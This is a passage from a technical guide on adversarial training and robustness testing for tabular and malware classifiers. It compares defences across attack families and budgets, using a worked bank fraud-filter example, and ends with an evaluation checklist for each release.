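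The rewritten names are stronger evidence that protection can extend beyond the perturbation set, because they hide features that the training attack had left frozen. A classifier that used only PDFRate-B's four conserved features caught none of the files with rewritten names, but the detector hardened with those features frozen caught 98%. It had evidently learned to use other signs of malware as well.

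Reverse Mimicry, which hides a malicious script in a harmless file, was harder to resist. It puts the script at paths that SL2013 and Hidost do not read, so the altered file's row can look much like the original's. Most of the EvadeML-trained detectors failed badly against it. On Hidost, feature-space training with conserved features did nearly 20 percentage points better than using the conserved features alone. But training cannot restore information that the features leave out, so the developer would have to add features that record the missing paths.

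Tong and colleagues did not compare the two training methods on entirely equal terms. To save time, they used only 40 malicious files for retraining with EvadeML, whereas their standard procedure attacks every malicious file in the training data. EvadeML also stops once a file evades the detector, while the feature-space attack continues until no single change improves its objective. With more files and a longer search, training on the real attack might have protected against a wider range of attacks. They did not retrain PDFRate-B with EvadeML because it already resisted that attack, so its failures against other attacks are not evidence about training on a real attack.

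Feature-space training gave wider protection but reduced PDFRate-R's AUC from above 0.999 to just under 0.99, with most of the loss at the low false positive rates that a malware filter needs. Such training does not always protect widely. Training on PGD rows did almost nothing to protect the random-forest malware detector.

### The same changes, found in a different way

*REPLICANT* tests a new search method and new changes separately. McFadden and colleagues gave two attacks the same list of possible changes to Android malware. Each change transplants a code fragment from a harmless app, which adds a known group of features. One attack, APG, picks fragments greedily for one app at a time, so it tends to use the same few. The other, also called REPLICANT, uses reinforcement learning and tries many different sequences of fragments as it learns.

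They hardened seven types of detector with each attack for 15 rounds, then ran both attacks with full access to the hardened models. The table gives the share of malware that evaded detection.

| Detector | Trained on APG, attacked by APG | Trained on APG, attacked by REPLICANT | Trained on REPLICANT, attacked by APG | Trained on REPLICANT, attacked by REPLICANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 7.8% | 77.4% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
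| Support vector machine | 100.0% | 99.9% | 10.1% | 9.8% |
| HCC, a neural network | 46.6% | 25.7% | 51.2% | 18.2% |
| Average of all seven | 35.6% | 62.4% | 16.3% | 9.9% |

A developer who hardened the random forest with APG and tested it with APG would think it stopped more than 92% of evasions, but an attacker with the same fragments and a better search could still evade it more than three-quarters of the time. Training on REPLICANT protected most of the detectors against both attacks, probably because its varied sequences covered more of the possible combinations. The main exception was HCC, which APG still evaded about half the time. Models trained against profit-seeking attackers also resisted attackers with a flat budget, who make the same edits under a different limit.

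McFadden and colleagues then tested changes that the detectors had not seen in training. They trained the detectors against attackers who had only half of the fragments, then gave the attackers the rest in steps. Against detectors trained on its own attacks, REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time with the original half and 91.3% of the time with all the fragments. Against detectors trained on APG, its success rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%.

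The added fragments were also pieces of harmless code, but they gave the attacker combinations of features that the training had not covered. A defender who describes an attack family loosely, as "adding harmless code" or "changing account details", may therefore overestimate how much of it the training covers.

The broader protection again came with a larger drop in F1 on unaltered data. Average F1 in the first month after training fell from 80.4% to 74.8% for detectors trained on REPLICANT and to 77.3% for those trained on APG.

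### Larger budgets and different shapes of change

Li and colleagues (2026) got a more pessimistic result when they hardened a Windows malware detector, although the detector reads programs as images, so the result applies to tables only by analogy. Training it on either PGD or MalGuise did not reliably protect it against the other. They used PGD budgets of 2 and 8 brightness levels out of 255. The table shows averages over five months of new malware.

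| Training | Evasion by PGD, budget 2 | Evasion by PGD, budget 8 | Evasion by MalGuise | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD, budget 2 | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| PGD, budget 8 | 1.2% | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| MalGuise, recent files only | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |

The model trained on PGD with the larger budget let through slightly fewer MalGuise files than the undefended model, but MalGuise's success varied by several points from month to month, so the difference could be due to chance.

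Protection against a small attack budget also did not extend to a larger one, even though the attack and the pixels were the same. Training at the larger budget closed most of that gap but lowered the detection rate for unaltered malware by almost 13 percentage points. Fraud defences can fail in the same way, as when a model trained against attackers with a $10 budget faced one with $1,000.

Li and colleagues propose, as future work, running both a PGD-trained detector and a MalGuise-trained detector and flagging any file that either one flags. An attacker who uses only one of the two attacks would still face the detector trained against it. But false alarms can add up. If each detector flags 1% of harmless files, the pair could flag up to 2%.

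### Testing on the generator used in training

A model can seem to resist attacks in general when the test rows come from the same source as the training rows. In *Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection*, Basuki and Kurniasih trained a GAN on three rare kinds of malicious traffic: botnets, web attacks and infiltration. They added the GAN's synthetic rows to the training data of five types of classifier, then used the same GAN to generate the test attacks.

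The results are relative drops in F1 from real test rows to generated ones. A drop of 100% means F1 fell to zero, and a negative drop means the classifier did better on the generated rows. Without synthetic rows in training, all five classifiers had a drop of 100% on all three kinds of traffic. When their training included the GAN's rows for all three kinds, every drop was zero or negative.

For one version of TabTransformer, Basuki and Kurniasih replaced the GAN's infiltration rows with slightly altered copies of real rows.

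| TabTransformer's training data | Botnets | Web attacks | Infiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synthetic rows | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GAN rows for all three | −24.8% | −3.8% | −9.8% |
| GAN rows for botnets and web attacks only | −25.0% | −0.9% | 100% |

The protection ended exactly where the GAN's training rows ended.

The GAN's infiltration rows were unrealistic. It learned from only 29 real examples, and its output scored 8.6 on a measure of distance from the real data, where Basuki and Kurniasih classify anything from 3 upwards as bad. Training on these rows made TabTransformer recognize them, but its F1 on real infiltration fell from 0.86 to 0.75. That drop was measured on only seven test rows and could be chance. Another neural network's F1 was more than four times as high on generated infiltration as on real infiltration. If a generated row looks nothing like infiltration, a classifier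 is not necessarily wrong to give it another label.

Basuki and Kurniasih warn that this second network may have memorized the GAN's characteristic patterns. They consider TabTransformer's smaller gains a sign of genuine robustness, but it failed completely on the one class without GAN rows, which suggests that it has the same problem. They recommend that future tests use an independent generator or a standard attack such as FGSM or PGD.

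*Phantomware* (2026) makes a similar criticism of EXE-scanner, a malware detector trained only on adversarial examples. EXE-scanner was tested against the same attacks that produced its training data, so the results could not show how it would handle other evasion methods.

### Training on several families at once

The bank could train its linear filter against both the thief who cuts the amount and the thief who buys an older account. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, introduced two ways to do this. Both run every attack on each row, which gives losses L₁ to Lₙ for n families. They then minimize one of these quantities:

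average strategy: (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) ÷ n

max strategy: the largest of L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ

The max strategy trains the model against an attacker who picks the most damaging family for each row. Suppose the bank considers a Model C, with a weight of 1.5 on both the amount and the newness and a bias of −1.25, so the unaltered payment still scores 0.4.

| | Score after amount is cut | Score after newness is lowered | Average loss | Largest loss |
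|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −0.1 | 0.15 | 0.683 | 0.744 |
| Model B | 0.15 | −0.1 | 0.683 | 0.744 |
| Model C | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.681 | 0.681 |

Only Model C blocks the payment after either change. It clearly scores best under the max strategy, but its score hardly differs from the others under the average strategy, because a low loss on one attack offsets a high loss on the other.

Both strategies take longer with each added family because they run every attack on each row. A third method, multi steepest descent (MSD), builds a single altered row instead. *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) explains that MSD compares the families at each step of the search and takes the step that gives the highest loss. The families share one search, but they must all work in small steps, which rules out some attacks on tables.

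*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) used network traffic records to train on eight attacks together, ranging from FGSM to ZOO. The researchers generated all the altered rows against one neural network and used them to retrain 15 types of model, with "adversarial" as a third class beside "normal" and "attack". An evasion counted as successful if the model classified the altered row as normal.

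The average success rate fell from 56% to 25%, although the paper's conclusion gives the starting figure as 41%. Protection varied by attack. FGSM succeeded only 3% of the time and PGD 5%, but ZOO still succeeded 44% of the time and CW∞, which searches for very small changes, 39%. The models had trained on all four attacks. Some of the variation may come from averaging strong models with simple ones such as naive Bayes. An ensemble built from LightGBM, the best of the hardened models, reduced every attack's success rate to zero except ZOO's, which was 27%.

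These results do not show whether the ensemble would stop attacks other than these eight. A separate classifier identified with 97% accuracy which of the eight had altered a row, so the attacks leave recognizable traces. The hardened models may have learned those traces, as a credit model learned to detect the fixed-size shift that FGSM produces. The paper leaves unseen attacks to future work. Its altered rows also came from attacks on the original network, and nobody attacked the hardened ensemble directly.

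### Why families can conflict

Model C withstands either change only by a small margin, and sometimes no compromise works. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for the setting that Tsipras and colleagues used, which has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, and many weak ones.

In the earlier example with 900 weak features, suppose one attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.2, while another can divide a total change of 2 among the features however it likes. The second attacker can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1. Spreading the same total over the weak features would move their average by only about 0.002.

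| Features the classifier uses | No attack | Small shift to every feature | Total change of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Weak features only | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

Each attack forces the classifier to rely on the features that the other attack can overturn. Tramèr and Boneh show that no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy across these two attacks, which a classifier could reach by giving every row the same class.

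The conflict was milder in their experiments on small photographs. Models trained against a single family classified 71.0% of images correctly under L∞ attacks and 66.2% under L1 attacks. A model trained against both with the max strategy reached 61.1% when the attacker could choose either. If the families did not conflict, it could have reached at most 66.2%. Training against several families usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training against each one separately.

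A handwritten-digit classifier trained against three attack families appeared to resist gradient attacks, but it classified only about half the images correctly when the attack did not use gradients. Testing with gradient attacks alone can also overstate the robustness of tabular models. In one case, gradient attacks found no evasions of a botnet detector, but a genetic search found many.

With tabular data, a defender can check for such conflicts by extending Kireev and colleagues' method and blanking out every feature that any expected attacker could change. If accuracy stays high, one model can resist all these attackers with little loss of accuracy.

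### Attackers who combine families

An attacker can also mix attack families. If the thief splits a fixed budget equally between lowering the amount and lowering newness, Model C still scores 0.025. Splitting the budget gains nothing against a linear model. Tramèr and Boneh found a similar result for neural networks, where mixing L∞ and L1 changes to photographs lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

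Combining small pixel changes with rotations and shifts did more damage. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on the digits and from 65.7% to 56.0% on the photographs, even though a larger budget for one kind of change meant a smaller budget for the other.

A real thief may not face that trade-off, because someone who buys an older account can also spend less. If the thief makes both changes in full, Model C's score falls to −0.35, the same as for Models A and B. Flagging every payment that either A or B flags would not help, because both miss this one. If the same person could plausibly make both changes, the bank has to train on combinations of them, and it may need a third feature that neither change affects.

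### Preparing for changes that nobody listed

Some methods try to extend protection beyond the listed changes without naming the new ones. Dai (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, relates the loss of protection against a stronger, unknown attacker to how much the network's internal representation of an input varies. If h(x) is that representation, the variation over a perturbation set S is

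V = E[ max over δ and δ′ in S of ‖h(x + δ) − h(x + δ′)‖ ]

Variation regularization adds V to the training loss, so the network learns to represent all permitted versions of a row in nearly the same way. It compares the two altered versions of a row that differ most, whereas TRADES compares each altered version with the original. The developer must limit the weight on V, because a network that represented every row identically would have zero variation but could not classify anything. Dai found that the method can improve robustness to unforeseen attacks on images.

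Variation regularization would not have prevented Model B's failure, because a feature that never changes in training contributes nothing to the variation V. If h is the score and S contains only changes of up to 0.25 to the amount, V is 1 for Model A and 0.5 for Model B. The penalty therefore also favours Model B, which fails when the thief buys an older account. Variation regularization can help when an unknown attack disturbs the representation in much the same way as the known ones do, for example by making a somewhat larger change to the same features.

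Training on varied attacks can also help against attacks left out of training. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) tested detectors of faked images and found that adding more attacks to training generally improved robustness, including in experiments that held one attack back. In this study, PGD worked best in combination with an attack designed for the task. But when the attacker's model and data differed greatly from the defender's, adversarial training sometimes made the detector easier to fool. AUC on unaltered images stayed above 0.94.

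*Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) trains an image classifier on one attack after another. The classifier did better than those trained with competing methods on natural image corruptions it had not seen in training. Such corruptions are easier to resist than a new attack because nobody chooses them to fool the classifier.

Progress on robustness across attack budgets has also been slow. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) concludes that training on several attacks, changing the objective, enlarging the model and combining models all bring limited gains. It finds that new objectives such as TRADES improve only marginally on standard adversarial training, and that larger models and ensembles need too much computation to be practical.

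*Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes purification, which, unlike adversarial training, uses a separate model to remove the attacker's changes from an input before it reaches the classifier. The purifier learns what ordinary inputs look like, so it does not need examples of the attack. In *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025), purification held up much better than adversarial training against unseen attacks on images. However, a purifier that needs training can depend heavily on its training data. In the same paper, accuracy fell sharply, with and without an attack, when a purifier trained on one collection of photographs cleaned images from another.

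Purification works on images because an attack leaves noise that ordinary images do not have. A purifier for tables could similarly repair a loan application whose instalment does not match its amount and term. It would have much less evidence of tampering when the altered row is valid and common. For example, if a thief spends 540 euros instead of 940, the bank records an ordinary payment, with no sign in that row that the amount would otherwise have been higher.

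## Testing a hardened classifier and keeping it up to date

Most studies that propose attacks on tabular models don't test them on hardened ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 attack studies. All of them measured how often the attack fooled a model, and 44 considered whether the altered rows were valid, but only 19 tested the attack against any defence. Of those, 18 used adversarial training or a variant of it, and 15 tried just one defence, so few of them compare adversarial training with other defences.

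Only 15 of the 53 studies in the review checked whether evasions transfer from one model to another, 12 used a single dataset, and only one measured success by the money a bank lost. The review left out papers mainly about defences, so hardened models get more testing than these counts suggest. Even so, a developer is unlikely to find a published test that matches their own model, data and attackers, and will probably have to run their own.

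### The test, step by step

The developer first sets each model's alarm threshold to produce the false positive rate planned for deployment, measured on legitimate rows that are kept out of the final test. Without this step, a model can look robust just because it raises more alarms, as TabNet did on phishing links. Measuring a low rate accurately takes many legitimate rows. At a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 legitimate rows produce about ten false alarms, and chance can easily move that number by three.

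The developer next needs to run at least one attack that follows gradients and one that searches without them. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain that training can cause gradient masking, where a network's gradients become useless to an attacker although evasions still exist. A developer who runs only PGD would then mistake a failed search for a robust model. If gradient-free attacks do better than gradient attacks, Carlini and colleagues treat that as strong evidence of masking. This evidence is weaker on tables, because categories and rules can also stop a gradient attack, but the developer still needs both kinds of attack.

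The developer should count a row as evaded if any attack gets it past the classifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends scoring the best attack on each input. Suppose two attacks each get 40 of 100 fraudulent payments past a filter, and only ten of those payments get through with both attacks. Averaged over the two attacks, the filter catches 60 payments, but a thief who can use either attack gets 70 through, so the filter catches only 30.

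All the attacks have to obey the data rules while they search. Silva and colleagues tested a boosted-tree model that classifies network traffic from four features: bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the connection state. HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the model's predicted labels, changed 81.8% of predictions when it ignored the rules. Most of the rows it produced were impossible, with values as high as 247,739 in columns that can hold only 0 or 1. With the rows repaired, the attack changed 42.9% of predictions.

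AURORA's discount for unrealistic rows cuts the 81.8% to 0.12% and leaves the 42.9% unchanged. The tool then combines several measures into a score from 0 (least robust) to 100 (most robust).

| Attacks used in the test | Score, average over attacks | Score, most effective attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted to tables | 65 | 13 |
| Unconstrained | 83 | 73 |

Ignoring the rules can therefore mislead in both directions, because the raw 81.8% makes the model look more fragile than it is and the discounted scores make it look safe. Averaging also hides a large difference between attacks in the top row. ZOO never changed a prediction, while A2PM, which chooses new values from patterns in the data, changed 89.2% of them.

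The score of 13 may be too harsh, however. A2PM's altered rows were typically at a distance of about 2 from the originals, which is the distance produced by changing one category. The only two categorical features were the protocol and the connection state, so most of the evasions probably switched one of these. Silva and colleagues did not test whether the altered traffic would still do harm.

The fourth step is to raise the attack's budget and number of iterations. Li and colleagues gave their test attack four times as many PGD steps as the training attack. Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the iterations to check that the success rate stays the same, and raising the budget until every attack succeeds. If the success rate drops or levels off below 100% as the budget grows, the attack probably has a fault.

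He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, ran into such a fault when they tested five attacks on four types of model and 11 datasets. One attack, BIM, is essentially PGD without the random start. On a transformer trained on particle-physics data, its success rate fell from 100% to about 40% as the budget grew, because the steps were too large and overshot. With smaller steps and 20 iterations instead of ten, the success rate stayed high at every budget. A developer who had tested only the largest budget would have overestimated the model's robustness.

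When a table has immutable features, an attack may not always evade the model, even with an unlimited budget. The developer can unfreeze those features to confirm that the attack works, then freeze them again for the real test.

The fifth step is to hold out whole attack families from training. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing with the training attack is likely to overestimate robustness. Zeng and colleagues trained a neural network on CAPGD rows and tested it with CAPGD at the same budget. They scored it by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare fraud because correctly passing many legitimate rows does not inflate it. On the Lending Club loans, this training raised PR-AUC under attack from 0.105 to 0.316, slightly above the ordinary network's 0.308 without an attack. The network may do much worse against a borrower who uses another method.

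A bank that knows of three families of evasion, such as changes to the amount, the account and the delivery address, can train on two and test on the third, repeating this until each has been held out once. It must not use the held-out family to choose settings or decide when to stop training. The bank then trains the deployed model on all three. The held-out results give a rough idea of how well that model will handle a fourth family, though the fourth may differ more from the known families than they do from each other.

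In the sixth step, the tester studies the finished defence and designs an attack against it, called an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defences whose designers had already tried their own adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked against all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this step cannot be automated.

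The attack has to target the whole system. Suppose a bank blocks a payment if its fraud score s reaches a threshold t, or if a separate detector's score d reaches a threshold u. The tester can search for a valid payment x′ that minimizes

max( s(x′) − t, d(x′) − u )

Any payment with a result below zero passes both checks. A tester who attacks only the fraud score will count some payments as stopped by the detector even though a slightly different search would have got them through. If the bank later changes the detector, the tester has to design a new attack.

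Finally, the developer reports precision and recall on unaltered rows, recall under attack, and the number of valid evasions. If the results on unaltered rows are left out, a model that blocks most honest customers can rank first. The number of valid evasions matters because a harmless attack can still sharply lower a model's scores. In Zeng and colleagues' tests on simulated card payments, an unconstrained attack cut PR-AUC from 0.626 to 0.005 without producing a single valid evasion.

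### Which rows the success rate counts

Attack success rates can rank two models in the wrong order if testers attack each model only on the rows it already catches. This can happen even when two filters see the same 100 fraudulent payments.

| | Filter P | Filter Q |
|---|---|---|
| Caught before the attack | 60 | 90 |
| Of those, evaded by the attack | 24 | 45 |
| Attack success rate | 40% | 50% |
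| Still caught | 36 | 45 |

Filter P has the lower attack success rate, but Filter Q stops more fraud. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that robust accuracy equals one minus the attack success rate only when every attacked row was classified correctly before the attack. To get recall over all fraud, the developer has to multiply one minus the attack success rate by clean recall, which gives 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45 for Filter Q.

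TabAttackBench has the opposite problem. Its formula counts an attack as successful whenever the model misclassifies the altered row, even if the model also misclassified the original. Logistic regression classified only 63.7% of the particle-physics rows correctly, so by this formula an attack that changes nothing succeeds 36.3% of the time. He and colleagues included random noise as a baseline, and its success rate reached 65.9% in one case. An attack's success rate means little until the developer subtracts the rate that noise or unchanged rows would produce.

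TabAttackBench compares attacks by how far they move the rows as well as by how often they succeed. FGSM, BIM and PGD usually succeeded most often but made conspicuous changes. On census data, nearly all of their altered rows were statistical outliers, compared with 20% to 46% of DeepFool's and 14% to 34% of C&W's. DeepFool looks for the nearest point across the model's decision boundary, while C&W searches for the smallest change that works. In the benchmark, DeepFool combined high success with small changes most consistently.

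A small average distance can also mean that an attack failed. C&W's was zero in some tests because it changed nothing. The benchmark did not enforce rules between features, and PGD altered about half of the category columns, so many of the rows it produced would fail a basic validity check. Several of the datasets, such as the one on wine quality, have no obvious attacker, so the results are better evidence about the attacks than about any real threat.

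### Validity checks, detectors and human review

A bank can add other defences around a hardened classifier, such as validity checks. These take little effort and stop careless attackers, but an attacker who knows the rules can pass the checks by searching only among valid rows.

Clipping is a looser check. Zeng and colleagues pulled every numerical value more than three standard deviations from the mean back to that limit before classifying the row. With clipping, the network's PR-AUC under attack fell from 0.412 to 0.367 on online payments and from 0.501 to 0.326 on simulated card payments. Clipping was unlikely to help, because the attack moved each feature by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. Adversarial training raised the same two scores to 0.453 and 0.577, though again with the same attack in training and testing.

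Dyrmishi and colleagues describe a defence in which the developer deliberately adds rules by computing new yes-or-no features from important features that the attacker can edit. An attack that does not account for the new features is likely to produce an inconsistent row. But an attacker who knows the formula can recompute those features, as CAPGD recomputes a loan's instalment. The developer could keep the formula secret, but Carlini and colleagues accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and attackers cannot work it out by querying the system. A lender that reports which applications failed the check may reveal the formula.

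Detectors look for signs that a row has been altered. The review describes one for network traffic that combines three models. The first examines features the attacker can change directly, the second examines features that depend on those, and the third examines features the attacker cannot change. The attacker cannot affect the third model's output, but that model has the least information about what the attacker altered. An outlier detector would have flagged nearly all the FGSM rows in the census data but missed at least two-thirds of the C&W rows. An adaptive attacker can include the detector in the search, as in the formula above. Detectors also flag honest customers, so Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting how accuracy on ordinary data changes with the rejection threshold.

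Human reviewers can use information that the classifier lacks, for example by phoning the cardholder, but a successful evasion usually doesn't reach them. Attackers can also plan for inspection. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite an attack on fraud detectors that makes larger changes to fields that experts consider less important. A thief could also flood the review queue. If reviewers can inspect 200 payments a day and 2,000 arrive, 1,800 go uninspected, and the bank must release them or delay its customers.

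### Collecting evasions and deciding when to retrain

After deployment, a bank learns about some evasions from cardholders who dispute payments. This can take weeks, and some cardholders never notice. The bank can find other evasions by auditing payments that the filter passed. If one passed payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a random audit of 1,000 will find about one. Auditing payments just below the alarm threshold should find more, but it misses evasions with very low scores. The bank therefore needs both kinds of audit.

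For each evasion, the bank should keep the original payment data as well as the row, because a later model may compute different features. It should also check where the examples came from. Nassiri and colleagues recommend treating a tabular foundation model's labelled input rows as security-sensitive and paying attention to their origin and label quality. The same caution makes sense for retraining data, which a fraudster could also poison.

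Retraining against a new family of attacks is worthwhile when the expected saving exceeds the cost. Suppose a new attack gets 30 payments of 400 euros past the classifier each month, a loss of 12,000 euros. Tests suggest that a retrained model would stop 60% of them, saving 7,200 euros a month. It would also raise 1,000 more false alarms a month, which would cost 5,000 euros to inspect at 5 euros each. The net saving is 2,200 euros a month, so retraining that costs 6,600 euros pays for itself in three months. Waiting costs more if the attack is spreading quickly. A temporary rule that sends matching payments to reviewers can limit the loss until the retrained model is ready.

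*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a formal target. The defender sets one limit on the loss under known attacks and a higher limit for a grace period after a new attack appears. The loss must be back under the lower limit by the end of that period. A bank could set the grace period based on how much money it can afford to lose while it retrains the classifier.

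### Checking that old protection survives

Retraining on a new attack can undo protection against old ones. Dai and colleagues trained a classifier of small photographs against four attacks in turn: changes of limited L2 size, bending the image, slight changes to every pixel, and colour shifts. After training on the first attack, the network correctly classified 69.7% of images altered by it. Further training on bent images alone reduced this to 45.5%. Training only on images with slight changes to every pixel then cut accuracy on bent images from 54.5% to 11.2%.

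The table compares ways of updating the network. Worst-case accuracy is the share of images that the final network classifies correctly under every one of the four attacks. The hours include the initial training.

| Update method | Worst-case accuracy | Clean accuracy | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 2.5% | 90.4% | 16.1 |
| One known attack per batch, favouring those that cause most errors | 29.4% | 86.6% | 15.7 |
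| The same, with a penalty for changed outputs | 34.9% | 87.6% | 26.9 |
| Most damaging known attack for each image | 36.0% | 83.6% | 26.8 |
| New network, trained on the most damaging attack for each image | 37.4% | 84.3% | 61.1 |

Dai and colleagues introduced the penalty, which limits how far an attack can move the network's raw outputs, and they apply it from the initial training onwards. Simply replaying every known attack took the same time and gave slightly better worst-case accuracy, but clean accuracy was four points lower. On two other image datasets, training a new network worked better than updating the old one. For a small tabular network that trains in minutes, retraining from scratch on all known attacks is probably the safer choice.

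Replaying the bank's stored evasions is a quick first check, but the tester also has to run each old attack from scratch against the new model.

### Telling attacks from ordinary drift

A filter can also lose recall because ordinary behaviour changes, which is called drift. During a holiday sale, for example, honest customers spend more and buy from unfamiliar shops. Drift like this tends to appear in both legitimate and fraudulent payments, and to affect even features that nobody can manipulate. When fraudsters adapt to the filter, the changes should appear mainly in fraudulent payments and in the features they control.

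The scores of missed fraud are another clue. Suppose the bank blocks payments that score above 3. If missed fraud were spread evenly between 0 and 3, about a tenth of it would score between 2.7 and 3. If half of it scores in that range, fraudsters may be making small changes to a payment until it goes through. Neither sign is conclusive, because a fraudster may change a payment more than necessary or use the holiday sale as cover.

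Updating a classifier for drift can weaken its protection against attacks. *REPLICANT* tested this on Android malware detectors over three years, using active learning, in which analysts label selected new apps for retraining. Without updates, attackers with full access to the adversarially trained detectors succeeded 0.1% of the time. Updating the detectors with active learning improved detection of ordinary malware but raised the attackers' success rate to 19.4%. Retraining on both ordinary and attacked apps kept that rate at 0.6%. This method scored 49.0 on a summary of F1 over the three years, almost the same as the 49.8 for active learning without adversarial training. A team that updates its model every month should therefore also generate new attacked rows every month.

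### A checklist for each release

- Set the threshold on separate legitimate rows, at the false positive rate planned for deployment.
- Attack every malicious test row that the model catches, with gradient and search attacks that obey the data rules, and count the best attack on each row.
- Double the iterations and raise the budget. Investigate any attack whose success falls.
- Test on at least one attack family that played no part in training or tuning.
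- Have someone who knows the whole system, including its detectors and review rules, try to evade it.
- Rerun every older attack against the new model.
- Report clean precision, clean recall, recall under attack and the number of valid evasions.
- Set a date for the next audit of passed rows and a level of loss that triggers retraining.
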